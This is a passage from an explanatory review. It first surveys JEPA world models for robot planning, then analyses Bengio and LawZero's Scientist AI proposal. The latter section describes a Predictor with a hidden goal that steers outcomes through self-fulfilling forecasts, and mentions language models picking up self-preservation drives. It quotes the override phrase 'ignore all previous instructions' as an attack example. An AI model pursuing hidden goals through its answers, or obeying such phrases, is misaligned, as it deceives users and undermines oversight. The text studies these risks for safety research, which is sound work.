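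### What the small second stage shows

| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Video | More than 1 million hours, plus 1 million images | Under 62 hours |
| Record of actions | None | Seven numbers per step |
| Parameters trained | About 1 billion in the encoder, 22 million in the predictor network | About 300 million in the new predictor network |
| Clips processed in training | About 770 million | About 24 million |
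| Part used on the robot | Encoder | Predictor network |

Stage one used about 16,000 times as many hours of video as stage two. A team with a good encoder can evidently get a robot arm to do simple tasks with very little further data. Outsiders can do this too, because Meta released the code and weights for research and commercial use, and anyone can download the Droid dataset.

However, the ratio makes the addition look smaller than it was. The second stage went through its 62 hours more than 400 times, so the ratio of clips processed is only about 32 to 1. The new predictor network makes up almost a quarter of the parameters that run on the robot. An hour of robot data also costs more than an hour of YouTube, because someone has to buy a robot arm and operate it. Those 62 hours produced an agent for one kind of arm, working at a table with a suitably placed camera.

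The robot tests also don't show how much the million hours of video contributed, because Octo and Cosmos differ from V-JEPA 2-AC in too many ways. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by adding V-JEPA 2's embeddings to existing robot policies that map images and instructions to movements. Success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose by 7.4%. On a real robot, a policy with the embeddings beat one without them despite training on a fifth as many demonstrations. The encoder is therefore useful for acting, even in systems that don't plan with a world model.

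Adapting the same encoder to answer questions in words took, by some measures, more than adapting it to move a robot arm. It required an eight-billion-parameter language model and 88.5 million examples. The results are hard to compare, since the question-answering system led its class on several benchmarks while the robot system grasped a box one time in four. But this case does not support the idea that a passive video model is naturally closer to a question-answering system than to an agent.

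### V-JEPA 2.1 and RoboJEPA

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed stage one. V-JEPA 2 computes its loss only on the hidden blocks, so nothing directly trains the embedding of a visible block to describe what is at that spot. V-JEPA 2.1 includes the visible blocks in the loss as well. It also applies the training objective to several layers inside the encoder instead of only the last one, and it processes images directly instead of first turning them into motionless videos. The largest encoder grew to two billion parameters.

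Accuracy on Something-Something v2 rose only from 77.3% to 77.7%, but the error in estimating depth from the embeddings fell by half, and the score for outlining objects almost doubled. A robot's success rate at grasping objects was 20 percentage points higher with the new model than with V-JEPA 2-AC. None of the changes to the training method involves actions, so improving the passive model also improved the agent built on it, although part of the gain may come from the larger encoder.

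In RoboJEPA, Zholus and colleagues kept the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder frozen and enlarged the second stage. They combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, totalling 6,692 hours of robot activity, more than a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC used. The largest predictor network has eight billion parameters, four times as many as the encoder. The small second stage of 2025 was enough for a first working system, but the same group greatly scaled up the training on actions to build a better one.

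They measured how the error of nine-step predictions depends on the training computation *C* and fitted the curve

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(α − γ ln *C*),

in which *E* is the error that no amount of computation removes and the other letters are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to two billion parameters predicted the errors of the larger ones closely. Planning in simulated kitchens improved along with prediction, and abilities appeared in a regular order. Models learned to reach a place after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training and to move while holding an object after about three times as many. Getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²², and pushing an object towards a target took about 10²². For the last two, the team also had to train the models on longer chains of their own predictions. A laboratory could therefore improve a planning agent a good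 deal by working only on the accuracy of action-conditioned predictions, without ever running a planner.

On a real Franka arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's 65 to 80%, but this time the robot received only a photograph of the final state and had to find the intermediate steps itself. π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions, succeeded in 53% of trials on pick-and-place but 5% on grasping and none on lifting, perhaps because its training data rarely used the word "lift". Zholus and colleagues think their models have learned nearly all they can from the existing recordings, and that more varied robot data will now help more than larger networks.

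Some of the information a robot needs may not be in the video. In *Touch-JEPA* (2026), a planner using V-JEPA 2.1 grasped and lifted objects in 27 of 50 scenes, while one that had also learned from touch succeeded in 43. In one scene, the video-based planner squeezed too hard and still failed to lift the object high enough.

Zholus and colleagues first used V-JEPA 2 as their encoder, but larger predictor networks often collapsed and more data made training unstable. Switching to V-JEPA 2.1 fixed both problems. Yet V-JEPA 2.1 scores lower than V-JEPA 2 (58.8% against 66.0%) on IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. They suspect that detailed information about where things are matters more for a robot's world model than the features used to make such judgements. The two encoders differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show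 whether they are right. If they are, an encoder can become more useful for planning while becoming less useful for judging whether an event is physically possible.

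## What made planning with these models better

When a robot fails to move a cup, the world model may have predicted the push wrongly, the cost function may have rated the wrong outcome best, or the search may never have tried a good push. V-JEPA 2-AC's success rates don't separate these causes. Research that aims only at better prediction will also improve agents if most failures come from wrong predictions, but it will help them less if most come from the cost function, the search or a shortage of recorded actions.

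### Changing one part at a time

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the parts of a planning agent one by one and measured the effects. They started from DINO-WM, a 2024 system that freezes the image encoder DINOv2 and trains only an action-conditioned predictor on its embeddings. Like V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM plans towards a goal image with the cross-entropy method.

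In the simulated tests, a dot moves through a maze or a door in a wall, a pusher slides a T-shaped block into position (Push-T), and a robot arm reaches for a point (Metaworld). The team also trained models on Droid's recordings of real robots and tested them in Robocasa, a simulated kitchen that was not in their training data, and on 16 videos of a real Franka arm. The video test scores how closely the planned movements match the recorded ones, without moving the robot.

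Planning was clearly better with DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 as encoders than with V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 encoders of the same size, although V-JEPA 2 is much better at recognising motion. Terver and colleagues think the DINO encoders separate objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few embeddings in the grid and its motion is easier for the predictor network to learn. The later success of V-JEPA 2.1, which is much better than V-JEPA 2 at outlining objects, fits this explanation.

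How actions are fed into the predictor network mattered less. V-JEPA 2-AC treats the action as an extra item in the input sequence, and DINO-WM attaches it to every image embedding. A third method, which uses the action to rescale the signals in every layer, was slightly better on average, but DINO-WM's method performed best on Metaworld.

Training the predictor network on its own predictions helped up to a point. Two steps in a row worked best in simulation and six on Droid. Longer chains make the network less sensitive to its earlier mistakes but somewhat worse at predicting a single step. Two camera frames were much better than one, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Readings of the robot's own position also helped. Without them, the Metaworld arm got close to its goal and then wavered around it. Larger networks improved results on Droid but not in simulation.

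The cross-entropy method was the best search method overall. Following the gradient of the cost worked well on Metaworld, where the arm can move straight towards the goal, but did very poorly in the maze and wall tasks, where the dot may first have to move away from the goal.

The team then combined the best choices for each kind of task:

| Test | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
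| Maze | 81.6% | not tested | 83.9% |
| Wall | 64.1% | not tested | 78.8% |
| Push-T | 66.0% | not tested | 70.2% |
| Metaworld, reach | 44.8% | not tested | 58.2% |
| Metaworld, reach around a wall | 35.1% | not tested | 41.6% |
| Robocasa, reach | 19.1% | 16.2% | 25.4% |
| Robocasa, place | 21.7% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| Real-arm videos (score, not success) | 39.4 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

The V-JEPA 2-AC figures come from a version that the team retrained after fixing a bug in its two-step loss. The model's small lead at placing objects is well within the variation between runs. Most of the changes in the best combination are to the encoder and predictor, which suggests that better prediction helps agents. But Terver and colleagues warn that a model can predict the results of long action sequences faithfully and still fail at planning.

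### LeWorldModel and the use of action data

DINOv2 learned from 142 million images before anyone used it for planning. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, did without a pretrained encoder. They trained a small encoder and a predictor network together, 15 million parameters in all, on recordings of images and actions from a single task. Training takes a few hours on one graphics card and minimises

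‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + *λ* · SIGReg(*Z*).

The first term is the prediction error. The second prevents collapse by projecting a batch of embeddings *Z* onto 1,024 random directions and testing whether the values along each direction form a bell curve. Collapsed embeddings would form a single spike, so the penalty would be high. PLDM, the closest earlier system, needed seven terms.

On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. LeWorldModel represents each image with only 192 numbers and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. DINO-WM was slightly better at Cube, in which a simulated arm moves a cube. Both DINO-WM and PLDM were better at Two-Room, in which a dot has to pass through a door, even though the dot's position can be read as accurately from LeWorldModel's embeddings as from PLDM's. Maes and colleagues suspect that the predicted dynamics or the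 planning procedure explains LeWorldModel's weaker result there.

Changing the search method affected the success rate on Push-T more than changing the world model did. With the same trained LeWorldModel, the success rate was 96% with the cross-entropy method, 84% with Adam (a refined form of gradient descent), and 26% with plain gradient descent.

LeWorldModel's prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but did not rise significantly when the object changed colour. A system that never acts could use such jumps to flag physically impossible events.

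Recorded actions can also help train the encoder. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) presents EB-JEPA, a software library that includes a world model for a Two-Room task in which the wall's position varies. During training, an extra network is trained to predict which action was taken between two successive embeddings. The planner succeeded in 97% of trials with this extra task and 1% without it. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a similar failure. If most of the picture never changes, an encoder can ignore the pusher and the objects and still make its embeddings easy to predict. The same extra task fixed this.

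### Planning with perfect predictions

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much LeWorldModel's planner would gain from better prediction. They replaced the predictor network with the simulator, so that every prediction was correct, and kept the encoder, cost function and search the same. The success rate rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube but fell slightly on Two-Room, from 87.7% to 85.5%.

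Most of the remaining failures came from the search. In 86 of the 87 failed Two-Room episodes and 127 of the 139 failed Cube episodes, the recorded candidate sets contained no action sequence that would have reached the goal. When a set contained one, the cost function almost always ranked a successful sequence first. Gao and colleagues then went back to the learned predictor network and started the search near an action sequence from a similar demonstration. They also added a learned score for how well a sequence suits the start and the goal. Success rose to 99.2% on Two-Room and 94.7% on Cube.

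These are two simple tasks with one search budget. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study in *Search or Scoring?*, using models released by Terver, Yang and colleagues. For each failure, they used the planner's own world model to compute the cost of a known solution. If that cost was lower than every recorded candidate's, the search was at fault, because the planner would have chosen the solution if it had tried it. Otherwise, the scoring was at fault.

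On Push-T, the search caused 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of the improved model's 28. On the wall task, it caused 19 of 25 failures. On Metaworld, however, the known solution never had a lower cost than the planner's candidates. In one case, the model predicted that a movement would open a door, but the door stopped halfway.

Jia and colleagues then checked whether the distance formula or the predictions caused the Metaworld failures. The formula separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 when applied to the images the simulator reached, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.54 on the predicted outcomes, so the predictions caused the failures. In the Robocasa kitchen, with two models trained on real robot data, scoring was also at fault.

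A larger search doesn't fix bad predictions and can hide them. Suppose the predicted cost of each plan is its real cost plus a random error of typical size *σ*. If the plans are actually about equally good, the one with the lowest predicted cost among *N* will look better than it is by roughly *σ*√(2 ln *N*). That is about 3*σ* for 100 plans and 4.3*σ* for 9,000, the number these planners try. A search finds errors in a world model in the same way that Byrnes worried it would find errors in a cost function. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports this effect in a simulated maze, where extra optimisation mostly improved the predicted score rather than the result of executing the plan.

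On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues solved more tasks without the world model than with it. They averaged the 30 most similar stretches of recorded demonstrations and executed the result, which solved 127 of 168 tasks. When they used the world model to choose among the demonstrations, they solved at most 87. On Push-T, where the model's predictions were good, adding demonstrations to the planner's candidates raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 78 out of 96.

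Which part limits planning therefore depends on the task and the model. Even on Push-T, doubling the distance to the goal turned half of DINO-WM's search failures into scoring failures. Better prediction would help these agents little in simple simulations with nearby goals, but more in scenes that resemble real kitchens. This agrees with RoboJEPA, whose planning improved as its prediction error fell.

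### Distances that count steps

*Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) trained the encoder so that the distance between two embeddings tracks the number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. An ordinary distance between embeddings can be small even when the goal is many steps away. For example, if a dot has to go through a door to reach a goal on the other side of a wall, minimising that distance can leave the dot pressed against the wall.

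They gave every step before the goal a cost of 1. If *V*(*s*, *g*) is minus the distance from state *s* to goal *g*, training pushes it towards

*V*(*s*ₜ, *g*) = −1 + *γV*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *g*),

where *γ* is slightly below 1 and gives distant steps less weight. The recorded movements are random and often roundabout, so the loss penalises distances that are too long much more than those that are too short. The learned distance then reflects the fastest recorded routes instead of the average ones. In the best version, the distance can differ by direction, as in Hu's method for the cup.

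With small movements at the wall, planning succeeded in 71% of trials, compared with 55% for a JEPA trained only to predict. With larger movements, the success rates were 96% and 89%, and in a maze they were 63% and 54%. The maze result is based on 80 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

When Destrade and colleagues trained the encoder for both prediction and the distance, success fell to 61%, 85% and 43%. In these small tests, the planner did best with an encoder that had not been trained to predict. That encoder may not suit a forecaster, and they expect predictive training to handle chance events better. With a loss that favours the fastest recorded routes, an encoder can learn to treat a lucky outcome as a reliable shortcut.

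EB-JEPA improved the planning objective more simply, by summing the distance to the goal over all predicted steps, as LeCun's 2022 design does. This worked 8% better than using only the last step. *GeoWorld* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) kept V-JEPA 2's encoder but measured distance in a curved space that suits hierarchies, then refined the predictor network with reinforcement learning. On videos of household tasks, its largest model got all three steps of a plan right 51.7% of the time, compared with 50.2% for V-JEPA 2. The test counts a plan as correct only if its action labels match the recorded ones, so it doesn't show whether a robot could carry out the plan.

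### LeWAM: learning which actions to try

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The model has about 17 million parameters and guards against collapse the same way LeWorldModel does. It adds a learned action generator that is trained alongside the world model and shares its encoder.

The generator learns by flow matching. Training mixes a recorded action sequence *A* with random noise *ε* to get (1 − *s*)*ε* + *sA*, for a random *s* between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to output the direction *A* − *ε*. At run time, the network starts from pure noise and follows its own output in small steps to reach a plausible action sequence. Different noise leads to different sequences. In a test with two doors, LeWAM used both routes from the demonstrations, while a version that always gave one answer favoured a single door and sometimes hit the wall.

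To plan, LeWAM generates a short sequence of actions, predicts the resulting state, and repeats from that state. It builds many such plans in parallel, uses a few steps of gradient descent to reduce each plan's distance to the goal, and picks the plan with the smallest distance. The robot executes the first five actions, and then LeWAM plans again.

The main baseline for LeWAM is LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method. On contact-rich tasks, in which a robot has to push, grip or fit objects together, LeWAM raised the average success rate from 28.6% to 89.7%. On one of these tasks, Transport, in which a two-armed robot hands over an object, success rose from 2.8% to 83.3%. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, the average rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, but LeWAM's results ranged from 82% on Cube to 3.3% on Puzzle, in which the robot has to press buttons in the right order. LeWAM also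 made 32 times as many plans per second as the baseline.

Fu and colleagues ran two further tests that help show where the gain came from. They first used the action generator without planning, and it succeeded in 86.7% of trials on Push-T, Cube, Puzzle and Scene (a task with a drawer, a window and buttons). Planning raised this to 91.5%. They then removed the generator and planned with LeWAM's world model and the cross-entropy method. This version beat LeWorldModel on Cube, by 86.0% to 63.8%, but lost on Push-T, by 84.0% to 92.4%. Joint training thus improved the world model for Cube but made it worse for Push-T.

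On a real robot, Fu and colleagues tested only the generator. It succeeded in 33% of trials over three tasks, compared with 39% and 29% for two established robot policies. Nobody has yet shown that LeWAM's large gains in planning carry over to real objects.

### The gains by source

| Source of the gain | What changed | Success before and after | Use for a system that never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
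| Encoder | LeWAM trains its own encoder instead of using frozen DINOv2 (generator only, four tasks) | 79.0% → 86.7% | Yes |
| Encoder, through action data | EB-JEPA learns to infer the action between two embeddings | 1% → 97% | Yes, with recordings of others' actions |
| Dynamics | Gao and colleagues replace LeWorldModel's predictions with perfect ones | Two-Room 87.7% → 85.5%, Cube 66.2% → 76.8% | Yes |
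| Cost | Destrade and colleagues train distances to count steps (wall, small movements) | 55% → 71% | Only to estimate how hard one state is to reach from another |
| Search | Gao and colleagues start near a demonstration and add a learned score | Two-Room 87.7% → 99.2%, Cube 66.2% → 94.7% | No, unless someone asks it for a plan |
| Policy, with some change to encoder and dynamics | LeWAM replaces LeWorldModel (contact-rich tasks) | 28.6% → 89.7% | Only to forecast what others will do |

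These gains can't be added up, because the benchmarks differ even when they share a name. DINO-WM scores 66% on Push-T in one study and 92% in another. LeWorldModel scores 100% on Cube when each trial begins at the start of a recording, but 63.8% when it begins at a random point. Fu and colleagues also found that a robot that did nothing passed Cube's original test 42.7% of the time, because the cube was often already close enough to its target. They added a requirement that the gripper reach its goal position, which cut the robot's pass rate to 2.7%. The easiest tasks also leave little room for improvement. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) averages 96.5% on Push-T, Cube, Two-Room and Reacher, in which a jointed arm reaches for a target, but 73.8% on a new test in which conditions change.

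Better encoders and dynamics models would help a forecaster as well as an agent. But the largest gains came from better ways of choosing which actions to try, which are much less useful to a system that never acts. LeWAM's action generator is a partial exception. It learns only to reproduce recorded behaviour, so the same method could help a forecaster predict, for example, which way a person will reach for a cup.

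## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without regard to the effects of its answers

Bengio's programme tries to design a system that never acts. The system would work with statements in ordinary language, whereas the JEPA models work with embeddings of images and video.

### Theories and an inference machine

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide the system into a world model that generates causal theories and an inference machine that answers questions from them. Each theory *T* receives a weight that depends on its length and on how well it explains the data *D*:

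weight(*T*) ∝ 2^(−length of *T* in bits) × P(*D* | *T*).

A theory that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight, so it has to make the data about a thousand times more probable to reach equal weight. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions by weight. If two theories about a new drug are equally long and explain the data equally well, but one gives a 40% chance of serious side effects and the other 2%, the average is 21%. Ordinary training often produces a network that relies on a single explanation that fits, and a network that relied on the second theory would report a risk of 2%.

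The world model and the inference machine are separate because a description of how something works can be much shorter than a procedure for answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but strong play takes a large neural network. If the same holds for the world, researchers could learn the theories from fairly little real data. The world model could then generate as many practice examples for the inference machine as computing power allows.

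There are too many possible theories to list, so a neural network has to learn which ones deserve weight. Researchers have trained generative flow networks to sample causal theories roughly in proportion to their weight, but only in narrow domains where the theories are short. Such a network can also miss a good theory, and Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter.

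In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues keep the causal theories in the mathematics but focus on one trained component, the Predictor. It takes a context *x* and a statement *y* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the estimate is 0.05.

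### "X is true" and "someone said X"

Much of what people write is false, and a Predictor trained on it as fact would learn falsehoods. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to turn every piece of raw data into a true statement, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven theorems are entered as facts, while everything else is entered as a communication act, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes the true statement that this claim appeared in the society's FAQ in 2025. The method also covers text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", because the statement "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true or false. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) calls the same step a truthification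 pipeline.

Suppose the data contain a shop's claim that a cup is unbreakable. The data record only that the shop wrote this, so the Predictor has to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Suppose also that half of such cups survive a fall, and that shops write "unbreakable" about 90% of the cups that do and 60% of the cups that don't. The shop's claim then raises the probability that the cup is unbreakable only from 50% to 60%. If a buyer then writes that the cup broke, and buyers write this about 5% of the unbreakable cups and 40% of the others, the probability falls to 16%. A language model that has learned to continue shops' descriptions would still write "unbreakable" about three times out of four.

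The separation also matters for safety, because people often write about their goals. Bengio and colleagues think that a language model trained to continue such text can pick up human drives such as self-preservation. The Predictor would have to explain why somebody wrote the text, and its training would not reward it for imitating the text. LawZero expects this to make some familiar attacks on language models less effective. For example, an instruction to ignore all previous instructions would enter the system only as a record that someone wrote those words.

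Outside mathematics and science, few records qualify as plain facts, so the Predictor might never learn to handle the factual form properly. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that, whenever a record states that someone claimed X, the possible causes the Predictor evaluates include "X is true". They assume that facts will come to dominate its explanations, because one fact can explain many statements. For example, the fact that a compound is poisonous can explain laboratory reports, warning labels and news stories about it.

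A widely shared mistake can explain many statements too. If every textbook repeats an error, the textbooks might agree because they are right or because their writers copied from one another. Which explanation prevails depends on how much direct evidence the data contain. Bengio and colleagues present the dominance of facts as an assumption to test, and they don't promise that the Predictor will find the truth in moral disputes.

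### The posterior as the target, and the Explainer

The training target is the Bayesian posterior,

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *D*ₙ is the contextualized dataset with *n* records and *P*₀ is the prior, which favours short theories. The training loss *J*(*Q*) has to be zero when *Q* equals *P*ₙ on every query, and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues state this as a requirement and don't commit to a particular loss.

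They call the Predictor honest insofar as it approximates this posterior. An honest Predictor can still be wrong when the data are scarce or misleading. But the prior and the data alone determine the target, so it does not depend on whether an answer would please a user or bring about some outcome.

For difficult queries, a second network called the Explainer proposes hidden causes that might matter. Suppose the query is whether a cup will break if it falls, and the Predictor's immediate answer is 0.6. The Explainer proposes the statement "the cup is ceramic". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.8, and it gives breakage a probability of 0.9 if the cup is ceramic and 0.2 if it isn't. The answer by way of the explanation is

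0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

Training can reduce the disagreement between the two answers. With many hidden causes, there are too many combinations to add up, so the system samples some and averages the results. The Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, while the Predictor supplies all the probabilities. A user who doubts the answer can read the statements it is based on.

Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned about confident errors. At a tolerance of 0.1, they count a failure when the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% although the posterior gives it less than 90%, or below 5% although the posterior gives it more than 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive, and the conclusion follows from this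 assumption in two lines. The proof also doesn't rule out overconfidence on some rare queries.

Future harm is usually uncertain, so Bengio applies the guarantee about confident answers to statements about the probability of harm. For example, "the posterior probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, and enough computation would settle it. The Predictor can therefore be confident about such a statement even when nobody can be confident about whether the harm will occur.

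### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A network may have learned something that its answers don't reveal. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, the Predictor might learn to treat "the cup is intact" as if it meant "a person watching the camera feed would think the cup is intact". The two meanings give the same answer unless the camera feed is misleading, which is when an honest answer matters most.

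Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement has to keep its meaning across paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A theory that twisted the meaning would fit some of this evidence badly and would have to be longer to make up for it. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would contain inconsistent probabilities, which the loss penalises.

This reply is strongest where the data include many measurements that people didn't filter. In a dataset mostly of people's statements, "people would believe X" may fit nearly as well as "X is true". When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he named this drift in the meaning of hidden variables. He thinks it unlikely but can't rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare how the Predictor and an ordinary language model use words.

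Some knowledge may have no verbal form, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the Explainer can't reveal it. In his talk, Bengio argued that safety doesn't require a full solution, because a system that answers "unknown" too often is merely cautious, as long as its confident answers are true. That works for a guardrail that blocks whatever it is unsure about, but not if the hidden knowledge belongs to a process that produces confident but false assurances of safety. For that case, Bengio and colleagues rely on how they train the Predictor.

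### What training may and may not use

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the World Cup. The player can make the forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A Predictor rewarded for its accuracy after deployment would have a similar incentive, because its answers influence the people who read them.

Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive. No part of training may reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its released answers, whether those effects occur or are only predicted. The Predictor may still learn to forecast effects.

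| Training must not | The system may |
|---|---|
| Reward the Predictor because an answer led to a good outcome | Learn to predict what an answer or action would lead to |
| Choose between saved versions of the Predictor (checkpoints) by their errors after deployment | Choose between them by their results on the fixed dataset |
| Feed the effects of released answers back into the current training run | Include those effects as ordinary records in the dataset for a later run |
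| Favour Predictors whose answers are expected to reduce harm | Withhold a risky answer through a separate guardrail |

Reinforcement learning from users' ratings breaks the rule. So does training several Predictors, releasing them all and keeping the one with the happiest customers, even if the training code contains no reward. A developer would therefore have to give up some ordinary ways of improving a product.

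The right-hand column matters for reuse. Bengio and colleagues write queries about effects as *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*a*)), where "do" means that someone brings *a* about instead of observing it. A Predictor that answers such queries well is an action-conditioned world model whose inputs and outputs are statements. Consequence-invariant training restricts how the Predictor learns to answer them without limiting how much it learns.

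### A test by swapping futures

Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically. The definition uses relabellings of the possible futures that swap equally probable ones and leave the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every Predictor and its relabelled copy alike. A procedure that rewarded one future over an equally probable one would fail, because swapping the two would change the reward.

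They illustrate the definition with a number *z* that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the Predictor's published forecast for that step, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in this range becomes correct once published, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish. A Predictor with a hidden goal could drive *z* towards 5 by publishing 3/4 whenever *z* is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

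Left and right are symmetrical here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

*Q*(right | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | −*z*).

The Predictor that aims for 5 publishes 3/4 at both 3 and −3, which breaks the rule. But a Predictor that drives *z* towards 0 satisfies it, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and how many of them queries can express, which they haven't analysed.

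They prove that the posterior itself passes the test. A partly trained Predictor usually fails it because its errors are lopsided, so they impose the condition only on the training process. The condition is hard to check from the outside. They also leave open exactly how it relates to the simpler ban on rewards for consequences, though they argue that one standard kind of violation would break both.

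### Answers that change what they predict

Even a Predictor without goals has to deal with the effects of its answers. Suppose it publishes the probability *q* that a shop will run out of cups, and worried customers respond by buying more. If the real probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5*q*, an answer of 0.2 is wrong once people have read it. The answer that remains correct satisfies *q* = 0.2 + 0.5*q*, so it is 0.4. In general, the scaffold around the Predictor looks for a value with

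*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(the system releases *q*)).

The posterior stays well defined because the formula treats the release as an intervention whose effects the Predictor forecasts. No training signal comes from those effects.

Some questions have several self-consistent answers. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail, while a forecast that it will survive keeps depositors calm. Whoever picks between these answers helps to decide what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues move this choice from the network's weights to the scaffold, which is code that people can inspect and has to follow explicit rules, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted harm. If no answer is self-consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. The 2025 proposal also suggests asking what would happen if nobody acted on the answer. That removes the loop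 but may give a poor forecast of what happens once people do read it.

### The safety bound and its proof

If training reached the posterior exactly, the Predictor would have no hidden goals. Real training stops earlier and might produce a Predictor that happens to be dangerous. The main theorem of the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability of this.

The designers choose a harmful event *H* and compare two cases. In one, the Predictor answers queries behind a guardrail that withholds answers whose predicted risk is too high. In the other, the system never answers. The Predictor counts as dangerous if answering raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a threshold *A*_safe. For a rare harm, a threshold of 0.69 would let the probability roughly double. These probabilities come from the posterior *P*ₙ, so the theorem doesn't cover a hazard that the data give no reason to expect.

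The theorem states that at every step *t* of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The definitions of the two factors group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band.

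For the proof, let *p*ₜ(*B*) be the probability that the Predictor is in band *B* at step *t*, and let *d*ₜ(*B*) be the share of dangerous Predictors in that band. Step 0 is the random start. Then

P(dangerous) = Σ *d*ₜ(*B*) *p*ₜ(*B*)
≤ Σ *C*_bad *d*₀(*B*) *p*ₜ(*B*)
≤ *C*_bad *R*_shell Σ *p*ₜ(*B*)
= *C*_bad *R*_shell.

The first line adds up the danger over all bands. The second replaces each band's current dangerous share with its initial share times *C*_bad, which is at least as large by definition. The third replaces every initial share with the largest one, which gives the result because the band probabilities add up to 1.

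For example, suppose three bands have initial dangerous shares of 1, 3 and 2 in a million, and training multiplies the share in any band by at most 10. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most 30 in a million, no matter how training moves Predictors between the bands.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the bound is small. With an *R*_shell of one in a million and a *C*_bad of a million, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. Bengio and colleagues require only that *C*_bad be finite, and they argue informally that both factors keep the product small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under stated conditions, but the theorem doesn't supply a number.

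### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The argument for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to many users who were healthy at first. The chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, and the Predictor would have to misjudge one harmful reply after another as safe. With 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, that makes 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

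0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues say the 1% is only illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. *R*_shell is the actual share of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however those errors are related.

This caveat matters a great deal because the same weights produce all 10,000 judgements, so one flaw can cause all the errors. A Predictor might, for instance, systematically underestimate harm that builds up slowly. If one Predictor in a thousand had this flaw, the dangerous share would be one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues respond that such a systematic flaw must be rare within its band, and that training has to include enough queries about harm for these errors to raise the loss. Both points are reasonable, but neither brings the dangerous share anywhere near 10^−20,000.

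An appendix replaces independence with a geometric argument. Under further assumptions, the dangerous share of a band *B* at step *t* is at most

exp(*K*_train + *K*_start + ln *N* − *d*Ψ).

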